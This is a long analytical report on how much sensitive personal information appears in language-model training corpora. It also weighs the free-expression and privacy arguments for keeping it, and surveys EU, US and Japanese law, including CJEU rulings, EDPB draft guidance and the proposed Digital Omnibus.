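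Two estimates of how many phone numbers are in the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 smaller datasets, differ by more than a factor of 100. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues checked 100 of their detector's flags, judged 65 per cent of them correct, and estimated that the corpus held 38 million phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran the same detector on the same corpus and found its precision for phone numbers to be close to zero. Their own detector added rules that reject invalid area codes, part numbers and book numbers. It raised 1.28 million flags, from which they estimated about 278,000 real phone numbers. A separate pattern for numbers with the +1 country code added about 29,000.

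The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and the later one is more credible because it is based on a check of more flags, spread across five kinds of source. The Pile contains a lot of mathematics and code, where ten-digit strings are common. One example is 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which starts with a Dallas area code. Phone number estimates agree much better for C4, which consists of ordinary web pages. Multiplying the 2023 flag counts for C4 by their precision gives 18.7 million for Presidio and 15.1 million for the regular expressions, while Elazar's team estimated 19.7 million.

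None of these studies measured recall, which would require someone to find every phone number in a set of documents, including those no detector flagged. Even the corrected figures are therefore estimates of what the detectors could find, and the true totals are higher.

### What audits of text corpora have counted

Most audits of text corpora count identifiers because these have a recognisable form. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the English part of mC4, the largest of their ten corpora, contains 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The removal step for *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, likewise covers email addresses, phone numbers, bank and card numbers, IP addresses and web addresses.

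The 2023 audit of C4 did find text closer to the sensitive categories. Subramani and colleagues read the 100 documents with the most flags, which had between 999 and 6,888 each, and found that 8 per cent were copies of American voter records, with names, addresses and voter identification numbers. Another 31 per cent were lists of phone numbers with their owners' names. By contrast, about 98 per cent of all flagged documents had six or fewer flags.

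Measuring prevalence by document gives a voter list the same weight as a blog post about one person's illness, though the list may cover thousands of people. A random sample of documents will probably miss such lists. A developer who wants to know how many people are exposed should count people as well as documents, and search separately for the documents with the most names.

*Olmo 3* reports removing 4.9 per cent of its academic PDFs. This is the closest figure to a rate for a whole collection, but it is hard to interpret as prevalence. The paper gives no breakdown by category, so a leaked password and a patient's diagnosis count the same. The rate also excludes disclosures in documents meant for the public, which the engineers kept. In addition, PDFs from academic sites are a different mix of documents from the web at large.

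Another approach is to count the personal details in a trained model's output. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large collection of facts drawn from a language model. The collection includes a religion for 81,675 subjects and an ethnicity for 49,799. Such details appear mainly for people whose public reputation they help to explain, such as disability for Paralympic athletes. These figures can't replace a corpus count, because a model may omit much of what its training data contained about private people and may generate a religion that appeared in no document.

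*Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* provides the best evidence on sensitive disclosures in web text, although its aim was to collect examples for training a detector, not to measure prevalence. It kept 1,216 texts from a sample of 2.61 million, after filters that discarded many real disclosures. One small model had flagged 72,262 texts in the sample, and a check of 100 flags found that 11 per cent were correct. That implies about 7,900 texts with sensitive disclosures, or 0.3 per cent of the sample. Because only 100 flags were checked, the plausible range is roughly 0.16 to 0.52 per cent.

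Even this is probably an underestimate, since the model was given only texts in which a program had recognised a name, and nobody measured how many disclosures it missed. If English web pages had the same rate, the web part of the *Olmo 3* mix would contain five to sixteen million documents with sensitive disclosures. That assumption is very uncertain, because Japan's legal list includes crime and leaves out sexual orientation, and Japanese websites may differ from English ones in how often they name people.

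The 1,216 texts also give some idea of which categories of sensitive data are most common. Medical history accounts for 377 and disability for 316, while creed, which combines religion with political ideology, accounts for only 50. These proportions may partly reflect which categories are easiest to detect with the models. None of the audits described here separately counts statements about people's political opinions in a text corpus. Counting politically slanted documents would not provide that figure, since a slanted article may not disclose anyone's views.

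## Whether posting something publicly permits its use: free expression and privacy

Most sensitive disclosures in a web corpus come from pages that anyone can open, but developers must still decide whether that openness amounts to permission. As Hong and colleagues note, people who scrape the web often defend it by saying that the data was already public. Many privacy scholars reject this defence, because someone who describes her chemotherapy on a patients' forum has not agreed to share it with everyone for every purpose. Both sides appeal to free expression. Defenders of scraping fear that deleting testimony removes voices from what models learn, while critics fear that people will stop speaking if they expect their words to be reused.

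### The case for keeping public text

The first argument for keeping such text is that its author chose to publish it. A person who blogs about leaving a church on an open page presumably wants strangers to read it.

That argument is convincing for a columnist or a campaigner, but weaker for people who did not upload the text themselves or could not have foreseen its use. The CVs in the CommonPool audit are a fair test, because people write CVs to be read. Of the 168 that Hong and colleagues matched to real applicants, 107 were on image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest, so many of them may be copies or uploads by someone else. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had records for only 70 of the 168, and most of those were online before 2022. Their owners were looking for work and could hardly have chosen to help train today's popular chatbots, which did not yet exist.

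Supporters add that political, religious and medical testimony is valuable speech. According to Media Defence's *Freedom of Expression and Online Restrictions*, the European Court of Human Rights applies the right to free expression to all types of online message. In one case it ruled for a political party whose app let voters anonymously share photographs of their invalid ballot papers and explain their votes. Personal accounts also contain things textbooks leave out, such as what it is like to work through a drug's side effects.

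But the voters in that case made their political point without giving their names. A sensitive disclosure combines a message with details that identify the speaker, and the message may be valuable without those details. An account of chemotherapy loses little of its value without the patient's name, while a bishop's announcement that he is gay loses nearly all of its value without his. The value of testimony is therefore a good reason to keep its substance, but only sometimes a reason to keep the speaker's identity.

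Deleting a post from a training corpus does little to silence its author, because the post is still on the web, where people can read it. Free-expression rights mainly restrain governments, and nobody has a right to a place in a company's training data. One missing blog also makes no noticeable difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The claim that deletion silences people is much stronger when a filter removes a whole kind of testimony. A model that had learned about epilepsy only from clinicians would probably give worse answers about living with it. Its users and other people with epilepsy would lose more than any one author.

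Finally, supporters argue that learning from a text is different from republishing it. A newspaper that reprints a post shows it to new readers, whereas training only adjusts a model's parameters. This is usually right, except when a model memorises the text. Hong and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorised. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted amendment to the Definition of Personal Information* describes a 2024 California bill, AB 1008, under which personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". The statute's examples include AI systems that can output personal information. A developer in California therefore cannot assume that a diagnosis stops being personal information once it exists only in a model's parameters.

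The claim that deletion silences people is also in tension with the claim that a model can learn from their posts harmlessly, without republishing them. Together they require a model to pass on some of what people wrote, but not too much. Both claims can hold only if models absorb the general content of testimony and none of the particulars about the person. A developer who relies on both therefore has good reason to remove identifying details and keep the rest.

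### The case for leaving it out

Critics first point out that the person who uploads information is often not the person it describes, as with the child in the hospital bed. The author's freedom to speak still matters in such cases, but the author's willingness to publish does not substitute for the subject's. A man who writes about his sister's schizophrenia can reasonably say that the story is also his, which may justify publishing it but doesn't entitle him to license her diagnosis to a company.

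Even people who write about themselves usually have an audience in mind. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of contextual integrity on this point. She holds that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context, not just on whether it is secret or public. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. For example, when a patient tells a doctor about a depression in confidence, the doctor can tell a specialist within the norms of medicine. Telling the patient's employer would violate those norms because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

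A patient who posts on a cancer forum expects the readers to be mostly other patients and their families, with an unwritten understanding that they are there to support each other. Using the post to build a commercial product changes both who receives it and the terms on which it was shared. A post on page 40 of an old thread is also technically open, but few people will find it. Hong and colleagues, following other scholars, call this protection practical obscurity. Collecting billions of pages in one place removes it without changing the post itself.

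One objection is that the open web has few settled norms, and that people may come to accept scraping simply because companies have done it for long enough. Nissenbaum's answer is to presume that established norms should stand unless a new practice better serves people's interests and the purposes of the context. Medical forums exist to help patients, so a model that helps patients might pass that test.

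Training may not be a flow of personal information at all. If a model learns from the post only that chemotherapy causes fatigue, nobody has learned anything about the patient. Engineers will probably never read the post either. Contextual integrity therefore gives a strong objection to models that reproduce disclosures, and a weaker one to training itself. It still counts against keeping disclosures in the corpus, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones a model will memorise, and against publishing a corpus, because anyone who downloads it can search for a name.

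A person who regrets a post can delete it, but copies survive. All the images in the CommonPool sample were available in March 2023, but 21.4 per cent failed to download in April 2025. Just over a third of the failures were dead links, and 19 per cent were links the downloader had no permission to open. Some images may have disappeared only because a site closed. The captions are still in the published dataset, so a parent who took down a photograph of a sick child would not have removed the child's name and illness from the caption. People can ask to be taken out of the dataset, but only if they know they are in it.

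The remaining argument is that fear of reuse makes people censor themselves. In its July 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection may create a sense of surveillance, or "chilling effect", and so undermine free expression. It says people might hold back because someone could use a model to identify a person who meant to write anonymously, especially if the model can search the web, or to build profiles of people.

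The EDPB does not measure the effect, which depends on people knowing about scraping and expecting it to affect them. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may post regardless. But if the effect is real, it probably falls most heavily on people with something sensitive to say, and the argument for keeping text is meant to protect their testimony. A filter would also struggle to prevent the effect, because writers who do not know about the filter will not feel safer.

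### What European law counts as made public

The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, but Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban on processing sensitive data when the information is "manifestly made public" by the person it concerns. The exception does not cover information disclosed by relatives, reporters or strangers. A developer who relies on it still needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data.

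The CJEU (2023) interpreted the exception narrowly in case C-252/21, a dispute between Facebook's owner, Meta, and the German competition authority. Meta was collecting data on what its users did on other websites, including some on sensitive subjects, and linking it to their accounts. The Court held that people who visit such a site do not manifestly make that visit public. The same applies to information they type into the site or convey by pressing a "Like" button, unless they have explicitly chosen beforehand to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. Where a site has privacy settings, the person must have chosen them "with full knowledge of the facts".

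This test is hard to apply to scraped text, because a saved page doesn't show which settings its author saw, whether "public" was the default, or whether the author understood what that meant. A signed opinion column passes easily, but a comment on a small forum might not, because its author may have thought only members could read it.

A year later, the CJEU ruled in a case brought by Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion open to the public. *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) held that this did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, for personalised advertising. The Court left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had made the fact itself manifestly public. If he had, SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case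 brought by Max Schrems* explains, companies could process that information in compliance with the GDPR. The case concerned advertising, but the reasoning suggests that the exception covers only the data a person has published, not other data on the same subject. A developer could not, for example, use a man's public coming-out to justify keeping a leaked copy of his dating profile.

For personal data in general, the EDPB's draft also considers what people can reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, people who make data visible to everyone are, as a rule of thumb, more likely to expect others to process it, but they cannot always expect this for every purpose and type of data. Developers should consider the type of website, any access restrictions, and whether the person is a child or a public figure. In one of the EDPB's examples, users can reasonably expect scraping because an open platform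 allows it and tells them it may happen. In another, users cannot reasonably expect it because the platform uses robots.txt and a test to keep out bots, and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

Many ordinary sites fit neither example, because they don't block crawlers and have never told their users about crawling. Both examples also concern people who upload their own data. Reasonable expectations are only one factor in weighing a developer's interests against a person's rights, and meeting them does not lift the separate ban on sensitive data.

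Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with free expression, and to make exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work where necessary. The CJEU has defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, but has also held that not everything published on the internet qualifies. A newspaper may therefore be free to publish an article that names a politician's illness, but a developer who copies the article has a different purpose and would have to show separately that training a model counts as journalism or another exempt activity. That seems difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, though the details depend on national law.

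### Russmedia and sensitive data in other people's posts

The Romanian case *Russmedia* shows what can happen when the uploader and the subject are different people. Someone posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but it had already appeared on other sites, where it remained. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it considered the company running the website a mere host, and a higher court asked the CJEU for guidance.

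The Court held that the company shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that this was partly because the site's terms of use allowed it to copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. According to the CJEU's press release, a marketplace must look for sensitive data before publishing an advertisement and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to stop other websites from copying advertisements that contain sensitive data and publishing them unlawfully.

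Critics think the ruling endangers lawful speech. Daphne Keller, a platform regulation specialist at Stanford and former Google lawyer, argues that platforms will respond to the legal risk by removing far more than the law requires. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, cites Google's experience with a 2014 ruling that lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. People have asked Google to remove nearly seven million pages, and by Google's own count 3.2 million of the requests were legally invalid. Keller adds that identity checks would end anonymous posting for some users and could turn sites with sex-work advertisements into registers of sex workers. Measures against copying could also hurt artists and activists, who often want other sites to copy their posts.

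In Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025), Erik Tuchtfeld objects to the Court's reasoning. He notes that in 2022 the Court took 41 paragraphs to decide whether a copyright law requiring upload filters was compatible with fundamental rights, and approved it partly because of its safeguards for lawful speech. In *Russmedia* it didn't test the duty to filter against freedom of expression. He also expects platforms to block lawful posts whenever they are in doubt, because they are liable for unlawful posts that they let through.

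Others see the judgment as less of a break. Woods points out that it builds on earlier cases and depends partly on its facts, particularly the presence of sensitive data, and that a site is not automatically liable when someone scrapes it. But she finds it hard to see how a site could identify sensitive posts without scanning all of them. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) applies the ruling to social media platforms that spread personal content in their own interest. To protect free expression, however, it proposes that these platforms should not generally have to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason, with less protection for commercial accounts. This is a sensible compromise, but it is one regulator's reading and the CJEU has not adopted it.

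The ruling concerns websites that publish posts, so it does not decide what companies may do when they train models on those posts. It does weaken the argument that public posting permits use, because the copies of the Romanian advertisement were as easy to scrape as any other page. The critics' worry also applies to training filters. If keeping a disclosure brings legal risk and deleting a harmless page brings none, a cautious developer will delete too much. However, wrongly dropping a post from a corpus harms its author less than wrongly blocking it on a platform, because people can still read it online.

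### American exemptions and the First Amendment

American state laws exempt much more. In California, publicly available information counts as neither personal nor sensitive, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. Voters widened this exemption in 2020. TrueVault's *What is publicly available information under the CCPA* reproduces the wording, which covers lawfully released government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person, or "widely distributed media", lawfully made public. It also covers information released by someone the person had shared it with, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. According to Hong and colleagues, Oregon exempts government records, widely distributed media and what people have made public themselves.

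| How the information became public | Covered by the GDPR exception? | Exempt in California? | Exempt in Oregon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person posted it for everyone to read | Yes, if by explicit choice | Yes | Yes |
| A friend posted what the person had told them | No | Yes, unless the person had restricted the audience | Not on that ground alone |
| A newspaper reported it | Not on that ground alone | Yes | Yes |
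| A public authority lawfully released it | Not on that ground alone | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the largest difference. If a woman tells a friend that she is pregnant and doesn't ask the friend to keep it private, California's law may no longer protect that fact once the friend posts it publicly. European law would not treat her as having made it public. The American exemptions cover only lawfully available information, which excludes much leaked material, and it is unclear whether an obscure forum counts as widely distributed media.

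California considered denying scrapers the exemption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a June draft under which information gathered by automated mass extraction would not have counted as "publicly available". The legislature dropped that clause and kept the one about digital formats. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2024), supported the July version as a helpful restatement of existing law.

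The US Constitution limits how far such laws could go. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a report that police had released. The Supreme Court held that a state may punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information only to serve an interest of the highest order. In line with this principle, California's privacy act also exempts such information when it concerns matters of public concern. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing.

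A developer could argue from these cases that a ban on training with public text would restrict speech, but neither case settles that. *Florida Star* was about publishing, and training usually isn't publishing. In *Sorrell*, the Court objected that Vermont had singled out certain speakers and messages, and suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions might have been easier to defend. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it gives authors no claim against a company that chooses to leave their words out of a corpus.

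### The petition, the student and the forum post

Three of the six test passages show how these arguments apply. One is a petition in which Joan Pell and more than 400 others asked Tarrow council to keep an asylum hostel open. They spoke on a public question and gave their names because names make a petition persuasive. If they signed on a website that told them it would display their names, they probably made their opinions manifestly public. If they signed on paper and an organiser uploaded the list, that is much less certain. In a related US case, *Doe v. Reed* (2010), people who had signed a referendum petition in Washington State tried to keep their names private. The Supreme Court held that releasing such names does not generally violate the First Amendment, but that signatories might still keep their names private if they could show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment.

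The signatories, however, wanted to influence the council, not to inform an employer who asks a model about Joan Pell's politics. A model can learn the argument for the hostel from the petition's opening sentence, and the names add almost nothing except the risk of such questions. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the petition and remove most of the names, even where the law allows them to stay. A councillor's name would be an exception, because voters have an interest in knowing that the councillor signed.

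Dana Whitlock, the 17-year-old who took tickets at the Queer Youth Ball, has a stronger claim to privacy. The newspaper may have had every right to publish its reporter's story, but Dana said nothing in it about her sexual orientation, so she did not manifestly make her orientation public. Her age also counts in her favour under the EDPB's draft. In California, the story would probably be exempt as widely distributed media. If Dana had given the interview herself to encourage other queer teenagers, as the student in the CommonPool audit may have done, removing her name would take away something she wanted to say. Nothing in the story suggests she did, and the report of the ball is just as informative without her name.

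The forum post is the hardest of the three cases because it has the strongest arguments on both sides. "Quietheron" chose to publish their own account of a second round of chemotherapy, which could help other patients. Yet the pseudonym suggests that the author did not want to be identified, and they probably revealed by accident that they were Tarrow's only dentist. Under C-252/21, a developer would have to show that the author had explicitly chosen to make the information available to everyone, which is hard to establish from a saved page. The author's reasonable expectations would depend partly on whether the forum barred crawlers or warned its members about them.

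Removing a few words here would address most of the concerns about both free expression and privacy. Without the dentist's job and town, a model could still learn from the post what a second round of chemotherapy is like, but the post would no longer point to one person. If a developer left those details in and a model later repeated them to one of the dentist's patients, other members of the forum would have good reason to stop posting.

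## What the law asks of a developer who collects sensitive data by accident

Under the GDPR, saving a page counts as processing, so the ban on processing sensitive data applies as soon as the crawler stores the dentist's diagnosis. Editing the dentist's post before training would not undo its collection. Only the exceptions in Article 9(2) lift the ban, such as explicit consent or the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

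A crawler can't check whether an exception applies before it collects a page, because no program can examine the contents until the page has been fetched. The EDPB accepts in its July 2026 draft that developers often can't tell whether they have scraped sensitive data until afterwards, and that some sensitive data will probably get through despite their precautions. But the CJEU had already held in C-252/21, the Meta case, that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and can't separate the sensitive data from the rest when collecting it, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the entire dataset, even if it contains only one sensitive item that no exception covers. Taken literally, this would make almost every web corpus unlawful in Europe.

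### Finding a legal ground

Besides an exception to the ban, developers need a legal ground under Article 6. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work, because a company that scrapes the web has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Nor does a website's failure to block crawlers amount to consent. That usually leaves "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

- The developer has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
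- The personal data is necessary for that purpose, which means that no less intrusive method would work equally well.
- People's rights and interests do not outweigh the developer's interest.

The last of these can depend on safeguards. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company collects voice recordings without safeguards and fails the test. In another, a company generally passes because it trains a text model only on content people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. But that example avoids the hardest problem by assuming that the corpus contains nothing that people disclosed about others.

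A developer who uses someone else's crawl still has these duties. According to the EDPB, a scraper and a developer who reuses its data are, in principle, each responsible for their own processing. A company that downloads Common Crawl's archive therefore needs its own legal ground, and its own exception for any sensitive data in it.

### The search-engine ruling

The most promising legal argument for such a developer comes from *GC and Others*, case C-136/17. Four people in France had asked Google to stop showing certain links when someone searched for their names. The links led to a satirical montage about a local politician's relationship with a mayor, an article naming a former Church of Scientology spokesman, reports of an investigation into a party's funding, and reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, and the French data protection authority closed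 their complaints. France's highest administrative court then asked the CJEU whether the ban on processing sensitive data applied to search engines.

The CJEU (2019) rejected Google's argument that the nature of its work exempted it from the ban on processing sensitive data. The ban covers every kind of processing and everyone who carries it out. But a search engine operator only has to comply "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for listing a page when people search for a name, not for the sensitive data on someone else's page. The ban therefore takes effect when the person concerned makes a request and the operator checks it, under the supervision of national authorities.

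After such a request, the operator must in principle remove the link. It may refuse if the person manifestly made the information public, unless that person has compelling reasons of their own to object. It may also refuse if the link is "strictly necessary" for other people's freedom of information. The Court did not expect search engines to ask for consent in advance, calling that "scarcely conceivable".

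This arrangement is workable, but its legal basis is weak. A search engine indexes many diagnoses and convictions before anyone complains, and some exception presumably has to cover that period. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that nobody has established which exception Google was using.

### The EDPB's conditions and measures

The EDPB's draft cautiously extends the ruling to AI training. It covers only "incidental and residual" collection, meaning collection that the developer does not intend but that still happens despite measures to prevent it. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption. Developers have to assess four conditions case by case:

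1. The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. Any processing of sensitive data is incidental and residual, never intentional.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the processing includes sensitive data, and therefore to prevent its collection.
4. The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent sensitive data from spreading.

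The second condition probably rules out more than deliberate searches for people's diagnoses. A developer that chose to crawl a cancer forum would struggle to call the patients' disclosures incidental. The third condition may become harder to meet as detectors improve, because a developer with a good detector can assess what its corpus contains.

For the fourth condition, the EDPB lists minimum measures at each stage of a model's life.

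| Stage | Minimum measures |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Define precise collection criteria, filter out sensitive categories, and exclude kinds of website that structurally contain such data, such as social networks used mainly by minors |
| After collection | Delete sensitive data immediately or as soon as anyone identifies it, including after a request that plausibly shows the data to be sensitive |
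| During development | Prevent people from extracting sensitive data from the model, test its resistance to privacy attacks, and filter its output |
| After development | Monitor the output constantly, act immediately if sensitive data appears, and in the longer term consider "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model |

Developers must be able to show that these measures work, check them regularly and keep up with the state of the art. But the EDPB sets no minimum precision or recall for a filter, so a developer whose filter misses half of all disclosures can't tell from the draft whether that is good enough. The answer will depend heavily on what other detectors can do.

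The deletion step is especially hard because the CJEU also counts inferences as sensitive data, and the draft gives no guidance on how far developers should go to find and delete them.

As this is only a consultation draft, the wording may change. Even final guidelines would not bind the CJEU.

### Whether training a model resembles running a search engine

Search engines and model developers both automatically collect more of other people's pages than anyone could read. They usually aren't looking for a particular person's illness or religion, and they couldn't realistically ask everyone for permission first. The CJEU was most concerned about what happens when someone searches for a person's name. The closest equivalent for a model developer is a user asking a chatbot about a named person, which supports the EDPB's insistence on output filters.

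In one respect, a model is less intrusive than a search engine, because it is unlikely to reproduce a passage it saw only once, while a search engine is designed to retrieve every page about a person. The average disclosure may therefore expose its subject less in a training corpus than in a search index.

The comparison is much weaker for remedies. A search engine that accepts a request can remove the link from the results for that name and leave the rest of its index untouched. A developer can drop the page from its next corpus and block some of the current model's answers, but the EDPB acknowledges that nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. People can also find unwanted search results by searching for their own names, but they can't search a company's private corpus. The EDPB recommends publishing searchable lists of scraped websites and URLs where possible, which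 would help only people who already know which pages mention them.

A search result leads to an article with a source and a date, so readers can learn that an investigation ended without a conviction. A model may repeat the accusation without the source or date. The freedom-of-information argument for keeping a link is therefore harder to apply to keeping the same page in a training corpus.

Gumzej (2021), in *'The Right to Be Forgotten' and the Sui Generis Controller*, describes how the CJEU put search engines in a legal category of their own, even though they cannot comply with some basic data protection requirements. On this view, *GC and Others* was a special accommodation for one kind of service. Extending it to any business that finds compliance impossible would reward companies for choosing methods they can't control.

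The analogy explains why the ban cannot apply in full at the moment of crawling, but it does not justify waiting for people to complain. The EDPB's draft takes a similar position. It accepts that developers' duties depend on what they can do, but requires them to filter and delete sensitive data whether or not anyone asks.

### The Cologne decision on Meta

A German court had already gone further than the EDPB. In May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, then considered the ban on processing sensitive data.

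The court had no doubt that the posts contained sensitive data. Meta had taken steps to de-identify them, and heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that these steps covered full names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. The court thought this reduced the risk but did not make the data anonymous because, for example, faces in photographs remained visible.

The court held that people's own public posts fell under the exception for data manifestly made public, since an average user must know that anyone can read them. That exception could not cover posts about other people. For those posts, the court relied on *GC and Others* and held that the ban needed "activation", meaning that it would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove their data from the post or the training set. This applied at least where the company was not seeking sensitive data.

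The court knew that the CJEU had rejected a general exemption for companies that do not aim to obtain sensitive data. But it considered the earlier cases, on personalised advertising and medicine orders, too different from AI training. It added that a literal reading of the ban would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe. In the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, legislators had said that they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI and had recognised that developers need huge amounts of data. Yet they had created no special permission for collecting sensitive data by accident. The court concluded that the legislators could not have thought such collection unlawful.

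That last inference is doubtful. The court itself noted that the AI Act leaves the GDPR essentially unaffected, and an existing ban normally stays in force when legislators do not mention it. The argument from impossibility is stronger, but it could equally support the EDPB's approach, under which developers can still train models as long as they filter and delete what they can.

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer, welcomed it but told heise online that it was unclear whether the CJEU would support such a narrow reading of the ban. The Cologne judges had made only a summary assessment, and indicated that a full trial might require them to refer the question to the CJEU.

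Other German proceedings did little to settle the matter. Moos (2025) reports that a court in Schleswig refused a parallel injunction that August because the case was not urgent, and that Hamburg's data protection regulator decided against an urgent procedure of its own.

The Cologne decision gives only limited support to developers who scrape the open web. Meta was using posts from its own platforms, had announced its plans and had given account holders a way to object. A company that trains on Common Crawl has no account holders to notify. The court also held that AI companies' habit of scraping does not determine what people can reasonably expect.

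### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed resolving the uncertainty through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and a new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

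According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the exception would apply only when a developer does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains, and only with appropriate safeguards. Under the Commission's text, developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they identified. If removal required disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The EDPB's deletion step contains no explicit allowance for disproportionate effort.

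A duty to remove the sensitive data they identify gives developers little reason to search thoroughly, because a weak detector leaves them less to remove. The duty to prevent collection might correct this, but only if regulators checked how well the filters worked.

Member states disagreed about the exception. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that a special rule for AI would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In a note during the negotiations, the Council's Presidency, which chairs its meetings, suggested restricting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, a phrase the EDPB also uses.

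EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new Article 88 bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest, without consent, to process personal data for developing and operating AI. People would keep a right to object, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports. The Council also kept the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

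Many companies already rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88 bis would mainly make their position more secure. It would not lift the ban on processing sensitive data. A developer whose corpus included someone's medical diagnosis would still need a separate exception, such as the one the Commission proposed, or an argument based on *GC and Others*.

The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and says it creates massive loopholes for AI. Responding to a leaked draft in *KI* (2026), noyb had accused Ireland, which holds the Presidency, of putting AI companies' profits before Europeans' fundamental rights. Under the present rules, a company that trains on someone's data without an exception is breaking the law. If there were an exception, that person would have to argue about whether the company's safeguards were adequate,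 which is much harder to establish from outside the company.

Supporters say Europe needs simpler rules for its companies to compete. In June, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick agreement. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee as saying that the Council's text would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy".

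If European governments want companies to train models on web text, an explicit exception with enforceable conditions would be clearer than an analogy with search engines. Legal certainty is a better argument for such an exception than competitiveness, which on its own is a poor reason to process someone's medical history. Whether the exception also protected people would depend mostly on its conditions.

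None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, the existing ban applies.

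### Japan and Australia

Japan gave developers concrete instructions three years before the EDPB's draft. Its privacy law generally requires consent before a business acquires special care-required personal information, but makes an exception if the person, a public body or a news organisation, among others, has already made the information public. A Japanese developer may therefore collect a newspaper report that names a patient without the patient's consent, but would need consent to collect a neighbour's blog post about the same patient. The GDPR's exception would cover the newspaper report only if the patient had made the illness public.

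In June 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information without consent unless an exception applied. When collecting text for machine learning, OpenAI had to try to keep this information out, then reduce whatever had got in as soon as possible after collection. If it still found any, it had to delete it or make the individuals unidentifiable before turning the text into a training dataset. It also had to respect requests from individuals or the Commission not to collect such information from particular sites, unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse.

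These steps closely resemble the EDPB's measures before and after collection, but they explicitly allow the developer to keep a text after removing what identifies the person. They also set the creation of the training dataset as a clear deadline, before the data can affect a model's parameters.

In January 2026 the Commission published plans to let businesses acquire publicly available sensitive information without consent if they use it only to produce statistics, a category that would include some AI development. This exception would depend on how a developer uses the data, whereas the EU's proposed exception would depend on whether the developer collected it by accident.

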